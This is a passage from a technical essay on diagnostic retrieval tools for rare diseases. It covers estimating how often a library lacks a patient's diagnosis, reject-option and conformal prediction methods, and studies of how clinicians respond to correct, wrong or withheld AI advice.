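This works because each case in the library can be treated as if it were the next patient. If we took each case out in turn and looked for its diagnosis among the other 9,999, the search would fail for the 400 cases that are the only ones with their diagnosis. The search should therefore fail for about 4% of new patients from the same population. With 10,000 cases, chance alone would usually move this estimate by no more than half a percentage point. The count should be of patients rather than photographs, because a disease with one patient and three photographs would otherwise be left out of the 400.

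The weak point is the assumption that the earlier cases and the new one come from the same population. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) states this condition as exchangeability, meaning that the cases must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. A curated library does not meet this condition. Its curators may collect published cases, which over-represent rare diseases and can push the estimate up. If they require several patients before adding a disease, no diagnosis occurs only once, so the estimate is 0% even though many diseases are still missing. Undiagnosed patients never enter the library, and they are among the most likely to have a disease that it lacks.

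A hospital can avoid most of these problems by checking its own consecutive patients against the library. Suppose it reviews 600 patients, of whom 500 have a final diagnosis and 100 remain undiagnosed. If the library lacks the diagnosis for 45 of the 500, the share of patients with an absent diagnosis is at least 45/600, or 7.5%. It could be as high as 145/600, or 24%, if the library also lacks every undiagnosed patient's disease. This range is wide, but a precise figure from the wrong population would be more misleading.

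The share can exceed 4%. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) describes a set of skin cases in which about 20% have one of hundreds of uncommon conditions, some with only a single example. A library limited to the common conditions would lack the diagnosis for about one case in five.

### Flags among 1,000 patients

If the 4% estimate holds, 40 of 1,000 new patients will have a diagnosis that is absent from the library. A detector with the error rates that the Oxford energy score had on synthetic near misses would wrongly flag 5% of the 960 covered patients (48) and miss 23.5% of the other 40 (about 9). It would correctly flag the remaining 31, so about 39% of its 79 flags would be right.

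The same detector looks very different in other clinics:

| Share with an absent diagnosis | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 2 | 13% |
| 4% | 31 | 48 | 9 | 39% |
| 20% | 153 | 40 | 47 | 79% |

A flag that the patient's diagnosis may be missing from the library can deserve attention in a referral centre for undiagnosed diseases but mostly waste time in a general clinic. Some flags counted as false alarms are partly right, because the library may include the patient's diagnosis but no similar case of it.

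Many detectors will do worse than this one. The best score in the test on moles and melanomas had an AUROC of 0.592. If the scores of covered and uncovered patients follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that weak would catch only about four of the 40 at the same false-alarm rate.

Distances between faces have a similar limit for rare disorders. In the photograph pairs compared by Hustinx and colleagues, the distances for same-disorder and different-disorder pairs overlapped by 44.8% for rare disorders and 19.9% for frequent ones. For any cut-off, the share of same-disorder pairs wrongly excluded plus the share of different-disorder pairs wrongly accepted is at least as large as the overlap. A cut-off that accepts 95% of same-disorder pairs for rare disorders must therefore accept at least 39.8% of different-disorder pairs, and searching a whole library is harder than comparing a single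 pair.

Matching on coded findings can have the same problem. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic program for low-resource settings. Its scanner uses embedding similarity to look for rare diseases. In groups of 500 and 250 cases, average similarity was only 0.061 and 0.064 higher, respectively, when the scanner found the right disease than when it missed it. Both differences were statistically significant, but the paper judges them too small to support a decision threshold. A p-value below 0.001 shows that two averages differ, but the scores can still overlap too much to tell individual patients apart.

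### What a missed flag and a false alarm cost

A missed flag can lead to a child getting the wrong genetic test, or end the search for a diagnosis too early. A false alarm can make a geneticist discount a correct suggestion or order unnecessary sequencing. The more harmful a missed flag is relative to a false alarm, the more flags the tool should raise.

The table applies this to the 1,000 patients. The 5% row uses the error rates above, and the other rows are based on assumed bell curves of equal width. Harm is measured in units of one false alarm.

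| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Missed | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | If a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 19 | **48** | 200 | 960 |
| 5% | 48 | 9 | 66 | **138** | 498 |
| 10% | 96 | 6 | 108 | 156 | 396 |
| 20% | 192 | 3 | 198 | 222 | **342** |

A hospital can also express the choice as a probability. It should flag a patient when the chance of an absent diagnosis exceeds

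cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed flag)

If a missed flag is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, a patient should be flagged once the probability that the library has no record of their disease exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A good warning system may therefore flag patients whose disease probably is in the library. Suppose the library lacks the disease of 40 patients in 1,000. Flagging everyone produces 960 false alarms, and flagging nobody produces 40 misses, so flagging everyone does less harm once a miss is more than 24 times as harmful as a false alarm. A standing notice that the library is incomplete may then provide much of the benefit of individual warnings.

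Few hospitals can quantify these costs, but many could say how many flags their geneticists have time to follow up, such as 60 per 1,000 patients. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes setting this kind of limit instead. The developer either sets a maximum share of withheld answers and minimises errors within it, or sets a maximum error rate.

### Chow's rule and the nearest-neighbour version

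The theory of withholding answers, known as the reject option, is older than most of these tools. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a program that knows the true probability of each diagnosis:

withhold the answer if the highest probability is below 1 − t, where t = cost of withholding ÷ cost of a wrong answer

If withholding an answer is a fifth as bad as giving a wrong one, t is 0.2 and the program should answer only when its best diagnosis is at least 80% likely. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program needs to determine only whether the probability reaches that threshold, not its exact value. For a tool that returns ten suggestions, a wrong answer can sensibly be defined as a list without the right diagnosis, so the rule should use the probability that the list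 contains it.

*The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option* (Hellman, 1970) adapted the idea to votes among neighbours. The program withholds its answer if fewer than k′ of the k nearest records agree. With k = 5 and k′ = 4, it would answer for both of the children whose neighbours voted 4 to 1 for diagnosis A, including the child whose neighbours averaged a distance of 1.00. It could never suggest a disorder with only three photographs in the library, because that disorder could receive at most three votes. For rare diseases, then, this rule can give an answer it should withhold or withhold a correct one.

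Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, attributes the first of these failures to vote shares that always add up to one. Developers cannot simply add an "unknown" class, because nobody has a representative sample of unknown diseases to train on. Dalitz follows earlier work in separating an ambiguity reject, for a patient who lies between known classes, from a distance reject, for a patient who is far from all of them. The distance reject needs a limit on absolute distance.

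Another practical weakness of Chow's rule is that it assumes exact probabilities. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. They tested this on remote-sensing images with a manageable number of classes. A library with hundreds of rare disorders has too few patients to set a threshold for each, but a developer could set one threshold for well-represented disorders and another for the rest.

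### Combining ambiguity and novelty

Because a list can be wrong for either reason, a tool needs to weigh ambiguity and distance together. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best way to do this when the costs and distributions are known. In the terms used here, the tool should answer when

r + (cost of answering when the diagnosis is absent − cost of withholding when it is absent) × π/(1 − π) × g ≤ cost of withholding when it is present

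The risk r is the expected loss from a wrong answer if the library covers the patient's diagnosis. The share of patients whose diagnosis is missing from the library is π. The ratio g is how many times as common cases like this one are among those patients as among patients whose diagnosis is covered.

In this example, a wrong answer for a covered patient has a loss of 1, so r is the chance of such an error. Withholding an answer from a covered patient has a loss of 0.5. When the diagnosis is absent, answering has a loss of 2.5 and withholding has a loss of 0.1. With π at 4%, π/(1 − π) is 1/24, and the left side becomes r + 0.1 × g.

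| Patient | r | g | r + 0.1 × g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear match, ordinary case | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | answer |
| Clear match, unusual case | 0.2 | 10 | 1.20 | withhold |
| Several plausible diagnoses, ordinary case | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | withhold |

Only the novelty term stops the tool from answering for the second patient.

Franc and colleagues also derived versions without costs. In one, the developer requires the tool to answer for at least a given share of ordinary cases and no more than a given share of out-of-distribution ones. On synthetic data, they set these limits at 70% and 20%. With a score that measured only novelty, the tool misclassified 15.7% of the ordinary cases it accepted, compared with 13.3% for the best combination of two scores. A score that measured only the risk of a wrong class could not meet the limits. The novelty score and the combination had the same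 AUROC, 0.88, so a buyer who compared only AUROC would have missed the difference in error rates.

### Error against the share of patients answered

A single confidence cut-off gives the error rate for only one share of patients answered. Plotting the error rate against the share answered is more informative. The developer sorts test patients by the tool's confidence, from highest to lowest, and records the error rate when the tool answers for only the first 10%, then the first 20%, and so on.

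Suppose the tool's first suggestion is right for 60% of the 960 covered patients, or 576, and necessarily wrong for the 40 whose diagnosis is absent. If it answers for everyone, it is wrong for 42.4% of patients. A perfect confidence score would rank the 576 correct answers first, so the curve would stay at zero until the tool had answered for 57.6% of patients. A useless score would give a flat line at 42.4%. Leaving out those 40 patients would lower the end of the curve to 40.0%.

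Withholding answers for the 79 flagged patients lowers the error rate among the remaining 921 only to 40.6%, assuming false alarms are equally likely for right and wrong answers. The detector removes three-quarters of the absent diagnoses, but nearly all the errors were in covered patients. The number of undetected absent diagnoses is therefore worth reporting separately, because they barely affect the overall error rate.

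Chow showed that, if the tool's probabilities are accurate, the error rate can be calculated from the share of answers withheld at each threshold. This offers a way to check the probabilities. If lowering t slightly from 0.30 withholds ten more answers, about three of those ten would be expected to be wrong. If only one was wrong, or seven were, the probabilities need recalibrating before anyone uses them to set a cut-off.

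### How a conformal prediction set works

Instead of choosing between one answer and none, a tool can vary the length of its list. Conformal prediction is a method for building such a list, called a prediction set, so that it contains the right diagnosis at a stated average rate. It works with any ranking score. For a 90% set, a developer might proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 patients with known diagnoses whose own records are not in the library.
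2. For each one, measure the distance to the nearest record of the patient's true diagnosis.
3. Sort the 99 distances and take the one in position 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.82.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that has at least one record within 0.82.

If a patient's nearest records of disorders A, B, C and D are at distances of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the set is A, B and C. A patient with near matches for many disorders gets a long list, which reasonably reflects the uncertainty.

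The 90% comes from ranking the new patient's distance to the true diagnosis among the other 99 patients' distances. If all 100 patients are exchangeable, the new distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. In 90 of those ranks it is at most 0.82, so the set includes the diagnosis.

This is an average over patients and doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for each one. Suppose 900 of the 960 covered patients have well-represented disorders and 60 have rare ones. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 94% of the first group and 30% of the second, the total is 846 + 18 = 864, or 90% of 960. The 90% figure would badly mislead a geneticist who sees mostly the second group.

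### The gap left by absent diagnoses

The set can contain only diagnoses that have a record, so it cannot cover the 40 patients whose diagnosis has none. Over all 1,000 patients in the example, the sets cover 864, or 86.4%.

Xie and colleagues give general limits for this gap. If a set aims to cover a share 1 − α of patients, n is the number of earlier cases, and P(new) is the chance of a new diagnosis, then

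1 − α − P(new) ≤ actual coverage ≤ 1 − α + the smaller of 1/(n + 1) and α − P(new)

For a 90% set, α is 0.10. If 4% of cases have new diagnoses, actual coverage lies between 86% and about 90%. If 20% do, as in the dermatology example, coverage lies between 70% and 80%, below the stated 90%.

A developer who noticed only the drop in average coverage might raise the distance limit until the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 900 of the 960 covered patients. That would bring overall coverage back to 90%, but it would lengthen everyone's list without helping the other 40 patients.

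In a large library, most patients whose diagnosis is absent will still get a list that looks normal, because accidental matches within the 0.82 limit are common. An empty set would serve as a warning, but it occurs only if every record is beyond that limit.

### A symbol for "not in the library"

Xie and colleagues address this by letting the set include a "joker", a symbol that stands for every diagnosis not yet seen. The tool adds the joker unless there is enough evidence that the patient's diagnosis is already among the earlier cases.

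The evidence comes from diagnoses seen exactly once. When each of those patients arrived, the diagnosis was new, so they are the best available stand-ins for the next patient with a new one. A separate program, trained on patients whose diagnoses occur at least twice, scores how ordinary a case looks. The test then computes

p = (1 + number of once-only cases that look at least as ordinary as the patient) ÷ (n + 1)

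In the earlier example, the library has 10,000 cases and 400 diagnoses that appear only once. Suppose the developer divides the permitted 10% error into 8% for leaving out a known diagnosis and 2% for leaving out the symbol for a missing diagnosis. If 99 of the 400 once-only cases look at least as ordinary as the patient, p is 100/10,001, or 1.0%, which is below 2%, so the tool omits the symbol. If 300 do, p is 3.0% and the tool includes it. With this split, the sets have at least 90% coverage overall, counting the symbol as correct when the diagnosis is absent from the library.

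The guarantee gives limited protection to patients whose diagnosis is absent, because it allows the tool to omit the symbol for up to 20 of the 40 such patients in every 1,000. If the developer had allowed 5% for this error, the symbol would never appear, because p cannot exceed 401/10,001, or 4.01%. The tool would then miss all 40 patients and still meet its 90% target.

In simulations by Xie and colleagues, the best-performing version never showed the symbol when new labels were very rare, well under 1% of cases. That version estimates the share of new labels and adjusts the error allowances automatically. Its coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

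They also tested it on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, most of whom had only two or three images in the smaller reference sets. The target was 80% coverage.

| | 2,000 reference images | 6,000 reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Test photographs of people with no reference image | 33% | 5% |
| Overall coverage, counting the symbol | 80% | 80% |
| Average number of names in the set | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Sets that included the symbol | 77% | 18% |
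| New people whose set included the symbol | 92% | 55% |

The right-hand column is closest to the 4% example. For 1,000 photographs, about 180 sets would include the symbol. Only about 28 of those would be for new people, and about 22 other new people would get a set without it. Overall coverage was on target in both columns, so a hospital should ask for the bottom row as well as the overall coverage.

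A simpler method did better on that row. It turned the distance to the nearest image into a probability that the person was unknown, and treated "unknown" as an ordinary label. With 6,000 images, it covered 83% of unknown people. The comparison is not quite equal, because this method counted people as unknown if they were missing from the training images, even if they appeared in the calibration images, so each "unknown" label also stood for all of those people. When Xie and colleagues counted them, the average set size rose from 1.7 names to 6.7. For a clinician looking for a missing diagnosis, the better detection could well be worth a somewhat longer list.

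Another idea from Xie and colleagues should suit rare-disease libraries. Calibration takes patients who could otherwise be in the library, and if a disease has only one patient, moving that patient out removes the disease from the search. Their method keeps such patients in the training data and reweights the calibration cases to compensate. In one set of simulations, this kept the average prediction set below two labels, compared with 28 to 113 when they divided the cases at random.

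All these results depend on exchangeability, so a curated library undermines them just as it does the Good–Turing estimate. Celebrity photographs are also easier to match than patients, because two photographs of one person usually have more in common than two patients with the same syndrome.

### A warning, a longer list or no answer

For the 79 flagged patients, a tool could show its usual list with a warning, lengthen the list, or withhold it. The detector cannot separate the 31 patients with an absent diagnosis from the other 48, so any policy applies to all 79.

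Lengthening the list is the weakest response to an absent diagnosis. In tests of the earlier GestaltMatcher, increasing the number of suggestions from ten to thirty raised sensitivity from 67% to 76%. At that rate, the longer list would add the correct disorder for about four of the 48 patients whose disorder is in the library and for none of the 31 others, but clinicians would have twenty more names to consider for all 79. A longer list is useful when several library diagnoses fit about equally well. When the diagnosis is absent, the extra names have to come from another library, written disease descriptions, a language model or some other source.

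Withholding the list protects the 31 from suggestions that must all be wrong, although a related disorder on the list might have been a useful hint. It also takes the list away from the 48, and between 17 and 31 of them would lose one that contained the answer, based on the top-ten rates that Hustinx and colleagues found with the basic ranking rule (34.9% for the rarest disorders and 65.5% for the others). Weak matches can be valuable even when a tool has other sources. The rare-disease scanner in *NSIDDx* was the only part of that program to find the right diagnosis in 3.2% of one group and 6.8% of the other.

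Developers often assume that a clinician who gets no answer will simply do as well as without the tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US clinicians and 45 written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, several of these or none. An AI model scored all three conditions. One group of clinicians saw every score. For the other group, the program hid scores likely to be wrong and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. These are the results for the conditions with hidden or misleading scores:

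| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores removed the unnecessary treatment they had caused but did not reduce missed treatment, which stayed 11 points higher than without AI. That increase was statistically significant, unlike the seven-point difference in overall accuracy between withheld scores and no AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by two points among those who had.

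This is the best evidence here against assuming that abstention is safe, but it may not apply to every retrieval tool. The program withheld some scores and showed others, which may have drawn attention to the conditions that still had a score. A retrieval tool that hid weak suggestions and kept strong ones would create the same situation. Withholding the whole list could have a different effect. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier study of a conservation task, with a single all-or-nothing prediction, in which deferring to people did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues also used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, so only about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. A detector in real use would hide correct scores far more often. The study had no group that saw the wrong scores with a warning, the comparison a developer would most want.

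A warning keeps the useful lists and does the least harm when the flag is wrong. However, it also leaves the misleading names on the screen, and 61% of the flags in the example are false alarms, which could teach clinicians to ignore them. On balance, a warning is the better default when the tool suspects that the diagnosis is missing, at least while detectors are this inaccurate. Withholding the list makes more sense when the input itself is unusable, such as a photograph of a rash in a facial matching tool, because the list then has no value.

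The choice should also depend on what share of the clinic's patients the library covers. In the hypothetical clinic where it covered 70%, a nearest distance above 0.75 meant a 59% chance that the diagnosis was absent, which makes withholding the list reasonable. With 96% coverage, the same distance means only a 12% chance. That is high enough for a warning if a missed flag is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but hardly high enough to justify withholding the list.

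Telling a language model that it may abstain is a poor substitute for a measured cut-off. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested this on psychiatric cases that experts had sorted by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. Most models still gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the insufficient cases, and Gemma-3-27B did so in over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also declined to answer in nearly 60% of the cases with enough information. In general, models that made fewer errors of one kind made more of the other. A separate detector gives developers more control because they can set its cut-off according to the harm from each kind of error and how often local patients have a diagnosis missing from the tool's collection.

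When a tool withholds an answer, the clinician still has to diagnose the patient. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) criticises earlier research on abstention in medical language models for not distinguishing between the possible next steps. With a facial matching tool, the clinician needs another photograph if the child's head is turned. If the tool finds no close record, the next step depends on the child's features. When they are ordinary, the clinician has to consider whether the child has a syndrome at all. When they are distinctive, the child may need sequencing, or the clinician may need to search a different library.

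## How clinicians respond to similar cases, probabilities and warnings

A clinician can ignore a good suggestion or accept a bad one, so a tool's effect depends on more than its accuracy. The form of the suggestion matters too. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) gave doctors the output of one neural network in several forms. Seeing a percentage for each diagnosis made the doctors more accurate, but seeing similar images did not.

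### Probabilities against similar images

The network sorted pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. The researchers recruited 302 raters from 41 countries. Board-certified dermatologists made up 56% of the raters, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. Working online, the raters diagnosed sets of 28 real lesions, four with each diagnosis. They saw each lesion first without support and then with one of four kinds of support.

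| Support | What the rater saw | Average time | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The lesion only | 5.6 s | |
| Class probabilities | The network's percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 s | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Probability of malignancy | One percentage | 5.2 s | No improvement |
| Similar images | The four closest labelled images for each diagnosis | 16.5 s | No improvement |
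| Human votes | The share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | 4.5 s | Improved |

Raters took more than three times as long with similar images as with class probabilities. They rarely enlarged the small images, and did so less often as they worked through more lesions. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that raters tended to ignore the similar images over time.

The single percentage for malignancy probably failed for a different reason. The test required an exact diagnosis, and the percentage does not distinguish melanoma from other skin cancers. It could still help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy.

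The network's own average accuracy over the seven diagnoses was 77.7% on the public test set, so a rater who always copied its first choice would have scored about as well as the 77.0%. Raters who changed their minds nearly always switched to that first choice, so much of the benefit probably came from accepting the network's answer, which helps only if the answer is usually right.

### A display without a ranking

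Most retrieval tools show the closest records overall, so a rater can see at a glance if, for example, five of the six closest are melanomas. The program in this experiment searched separately within each diagnosis, so every rater saw 28 labelled images, four per diagnosis, whatever the lesion looked like. Raters had to judge by eye which group of four looked most like the lesion, although the network had already measured the similarity.

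The experiment therefore compared a display that ranked the diagnoses with one that did not. It is good evidence against showing 28 unranked images but weaker evidence against retrieval in general.

Tschandl and colleagues suggest that another form of retrieval might still help. They cite work in pathology by Cai and colleagues (2019), who found that tools for refining an image search improved users' experience and increased trust and usefulness. This only partly supports the suggestion, because doctors can trust a search more without becoming more accurate, and more trust could do harm when the library lacks the patient's disease. Refinement might still be useful then, since a pathologist who adjusts the search several times and keeps getting poor matches has some reason to suspect a gap in the library.

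In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) later tested accuracy with a more typical display. An experienced dermatologist and eight residents at University Hospital Zurich each diagnosed 100 lesions unaided. After a one-day break, they diagnosed the same lesions again with the six closest library images, each labelled with its diagnosis.

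Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The nine readers diagnosed 900 lesions twice, and 224 diagnoses went from wrong to right while 20 went from right to wrong. With the images, readers missed 14 of 64 melanomas instead of 21, and mistook 81 other lesions for melanoma instead of 171.

These results are much better than those for the 28-image display, but the mix of lesions may explain part of the difference. Almost 80% of the Zurich test lesions were ordinary moles, so a reader who answered "mole" every time would have scored well above the readers' unaided accuracy. The same strategy would have scored 14% on the balanced sets that Tschandl and colleagues used. The Zurich readers had been calling many moles melanomas, and the labels on the retrieved images could have corrected that habit even if nobody looked closely at the images. The Zurich study also had no comparison group that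 looked at the lesions a second time without the retrieved images.

The most common diagnosis among the six images was right 89.2% of the time, and only two of the nine readers did better. The labels carried useful information, but the study cannot show how much the pictures added. Giving some readers the six labels without the pictures would show this.

For a tool that may lack a close record, the most relevant readings are the roughly 97 in which the most common label was wrong. Gassner and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for these, but 12 of the 20 diagnoses that changed from right to wrong matched the most common label. Readers' confidence rose from 3.35 to 4.03 out of 5 for correct diagnoses, but only from 2.72 to 2.90 for incorrect ones. The smaller rise for incorrect diagnoses is encouraging, though the lesions that readers still got wrong in the second round were probably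 harder.

The study does not report reading times. Time could well be an obstacle in a busy clinic, since the physicians who became more accurate with Deep-DxSearch also rated it poorly for time efficiency.

### When the advice is wrong

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* that their PanDerm model improved clinicians' skin cancer diagnosis by 11%. An average like this combines the patients for whom the model was right with those for whom it was wrong, so it is a poor guide to the effect on patients whose diagnosis is absent from a retrieval tool's library, for whom every suggestion is wrong.

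In a second experiment, Tschandl and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice on 155 raters, with the network's class probabilities as the only support. For some lesions, they rearranged the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis came first. The median rater's accuracy rose by 9.5% with the genuine probabilities and fell by 6.3% with the altered ones. Raters at every level of experience were vulnerable to the wrong advice.

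An absent diagnosis could have a larger or smaller effect than the rearranged probabilities did. The effect could be larger because a retrieval tool will tend to suggest a disease that resembles the missing one, whereas a random wrong diagnosis is often implausible and a doctor may reject it on sight. It could be smaller if the tool showed lower percentages for a poor match, because the doctor would then have some warning, which the rearranged probabilities did not give.

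Such errors also arise without tampering. The same network correctly diagnosed 76.2% of the standard images, but 53.9% of pictures that patients had taken of their own skin, some of which showed kinds of lesion missing from its training data.

Experiments in other specialties found larger effects. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* studied pathologists who classified liver cancers with a computer assistant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The table shows the share of cases the doctors got right.

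| Doctors and cases | Right advice | No advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists, harder liver slides | 94.7% | 76.0% | 31.0% |
| Pathologists, easier liver slides | 98.2% | 91.7% | 65.4% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | | 45.5% |

On the harder liver slides, the assistant would have to be right about 71% of the time for pathologists to do as well with it as without it (0.71 × 94.7% + 0.29 × 31.0% = 76%). On the easier slides, where the pathologists needed less help, it would have to be right about 80% of the time.

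The liver figures probably overstate the harm. The "no advice" column covers all the slides of that difficulty, while the "wrong advice" column covers only the slides that the assistant got wrong. Those slides may also be harder for people, so accuracy on them could have been low even without the assistant.

The radiologists believed they were using a newly developed AI product, but the system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A retrieval tool could build similar trust by performing well on common disorders before clinicians use it for one missing from its library. Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong, so experience gives only partial protection.

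Every lesion in the main skin experiments had one of the seven available diagnoses, and raters could not answer that none of the diagnoses fitted. Tschandl and colleagues allowed that answer in a smaller test, in which 11 dermatologists and residents reconsidered suspicious lesions they had previously examined in person. The doctors did not know that the lesions came from their own patients. With class probabilities, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. Only two of the 79 lesions, a scar and a squamous cell carcinoma, were outside the network's seven diagnoses, which is too few to show how doctors respond when the correct diagnosis is not among the network's options.

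### A rare kidney cancer in Seoul

The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI의 희귀 질환 진단…최상의 판단 지점은 어디* on a study of fumarate hydratase-deficient renal cell carcinoma at Asan Medical Center in Seoul. This aggressive cancer accounts for less than 0.4% of kidney cancers, and the World Health Organization first listed it in 2016, so most pathologists did not learn about it in training. Doctors need genetic or other special tests to confirm it, and they may not order these unless they suspect it. They had suspected it from the start in only 36% of the 39 patients in the study who had the cancer.

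The researchers asked 21 doctors to read 30 difficult slides in two sessions two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. Seven were specialists in urinary and genital tumours, seven were other pathologists and seven were residents. About half used the AI in the first session and the rest in the second. Fifteen of the slides showed the rare cancer. The AI was a classifier that displayed a verdict for or against the rare cancer and a coloured map of the slide. It showed no similar cases and no confidence level.

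Median accuracy rose from 60.0% to 73.3%. The researchers then divided the doctors by how they had used the AI into a receptive group of 14 and a cautious group of seven. The receptive doctors benefited more from the AI's correct verdicts, but their final diagnoses also agreed with 80% of its wrong ones, compared with 60% in the cautious group.

Those two percentages overstate how often the AI misled the doctors. It was wrong on five slides, and each of the 21 doctors read all five, giving 105 readings. The doctors agreed with the wrong verdict in 75 of these, but in 60 of the 75 they had made the same mistake without AI. In the other 15, they had been right without it. In eight other readings, a doctor was wrong without AI but right with it, despite its wrong verdict.

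Counting the readings separately for right and wrong verdicts gives a clearer picture:

| Group | AI verdict | Readings | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Right | 350 | 71% | 85% |
| Receptive | Wrong | 70 | 31% | 19% |
| Cautious | Right | 175 | 67% | 71% |
| Cautious | Wrong | 35 | 43% | 49% |

Across both groups, accuracy on the five slides the AI got wrong was 35% without it and 29% with it. The doctors found these slides hard even without the AI, which supports the suspicion that the liver study exaggerates the harm from wrong advice. Five slides are too few to show what would happen with a larger set.

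When doctors had been right without AI, receptive doctors gave up the correct diagnosis in 13 of 22 readings, whereas cautious doctors did so in two of 15. Suppose a clinician would have recognised the right disease unaided in 10 of the 40 patients per 1,000 whose diagnosis is absent from the library. At these rates, a receptive clinician would lose about six of those 10 diagnoses and a cautious one about one.

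Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the advice, because doctors do not always give the same answer twice. Even when the AI was right, 36 of 367 correct diagnoses became wrong in the session with AI. The contrast between the groups is also partly a result of how the researchers formed them, which was from the doctors' responses to the AI. The contrast would be more convincing if the doctors behaved the same way on a new set of slides.

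If the pattern holds, then on these figures receptive doctors would gain more than cautious ones only if the tool's verdict were right in more than about two-thirds of cases. In the Asan test, the tool's verdict was right for 25 of 30 slides. GestaltMatcher-Arc's first suggestion was right for fewer than a quarter of patients with the rarest disorders. A geneticist who readily accepts its first suggestion when it is a well-represented disorder should be much more sceptical when it is a rare one.

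The doctors' attitude to the AI was unrelated to their experience or specialty, according to 정, and the researchers recommend training suited to each doctor. The benefit, however, varied with specialty. Median accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.7% among the urinary and genital specialists but did not change among the other pathologists. The residents' increase, from 56.7% to 63.3%, was not statistically significant. In the larger skin study, the least experienced raters gained most. The difference between the studies could be due to chance, since each Asan group had only seven doctors. Doctors may also need some knowledge of a rare cancer to judge whether the AI's output makes sense.

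The AI did not significantly change overall reading time. When the AI contradicted a correct diagnosis, doctors who kept that diagnosis took a median of 43 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for those who gave it up. Careful checking may have helped doctors keep the correct diagnosis, but the study did not vary reading time, and doctors who knew the features of the rare cancer may have had more to check.

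### Confidence levels and low-confidence flags

Doctors pay attention to percentages. In the skin study, raters were more likely to switch to the network's first choice when the network gave it a much higher probability than their own diagnosis. When raters kept a diagnosis that differed from its first choice, the network had usually ranked theirs second or third. A tool could therefore reduce harmful switching by showing lower percentages for patients without a close match.

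That works only if the numbers fall for patients with no similar case, and neither softmax shares nor GestaltMatcher's similarity scores reliably do. If the number stays high, a clinician who responds to it sensibly will still be misled.

A doctor's confidence also affects how they respond. Tschandl and colleagues treated a quick answer as a sign of confidence. After seeing the AI's support, raters changed 14.7% of their confident diagnoses and 37.5% of the others. Experts gained 13.4% when they were unsure and nothing when they were confident, so Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it.

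This advice suits common lesions that an expert has seen thousands of times. It is riskier for a disease the expert has never seen, because it may look like a familiar one. Many of the pathologists who missed the rare kidney cancer may have had no reason to feel unsure.

A low-confidence flag could help when a tool's errors are concentrated among its less certain answers. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes an experiment in which pathologists made 920 readings with AI support, including 312 of slides with carcinoma. They missed the carcinoma in 35 readings. The AI was also wrong in 19 of these, which came from only six cases. All six had low confidence scores and visible problems, such as artefacts, tissue cut at an angle, or normal-looking tissue lying over an invasive cancer.

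A flag on low scores would therefore have covered all the shared errors. In five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had found the carcinoma without AI, so a flag might have been enough to prevent the mistake. In the other 14, the pathologist would probably have needed more than a warning, such as a fresh section of the tissue or a colleague's opinion. The flag's value also depends on how many slides with correct answers have low scores, because each would produce a false alarm.

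Hiding doubtful results did not reduce missed treatment in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, although hiding a result is a stronger measure than flagging it.

### Prediction sets

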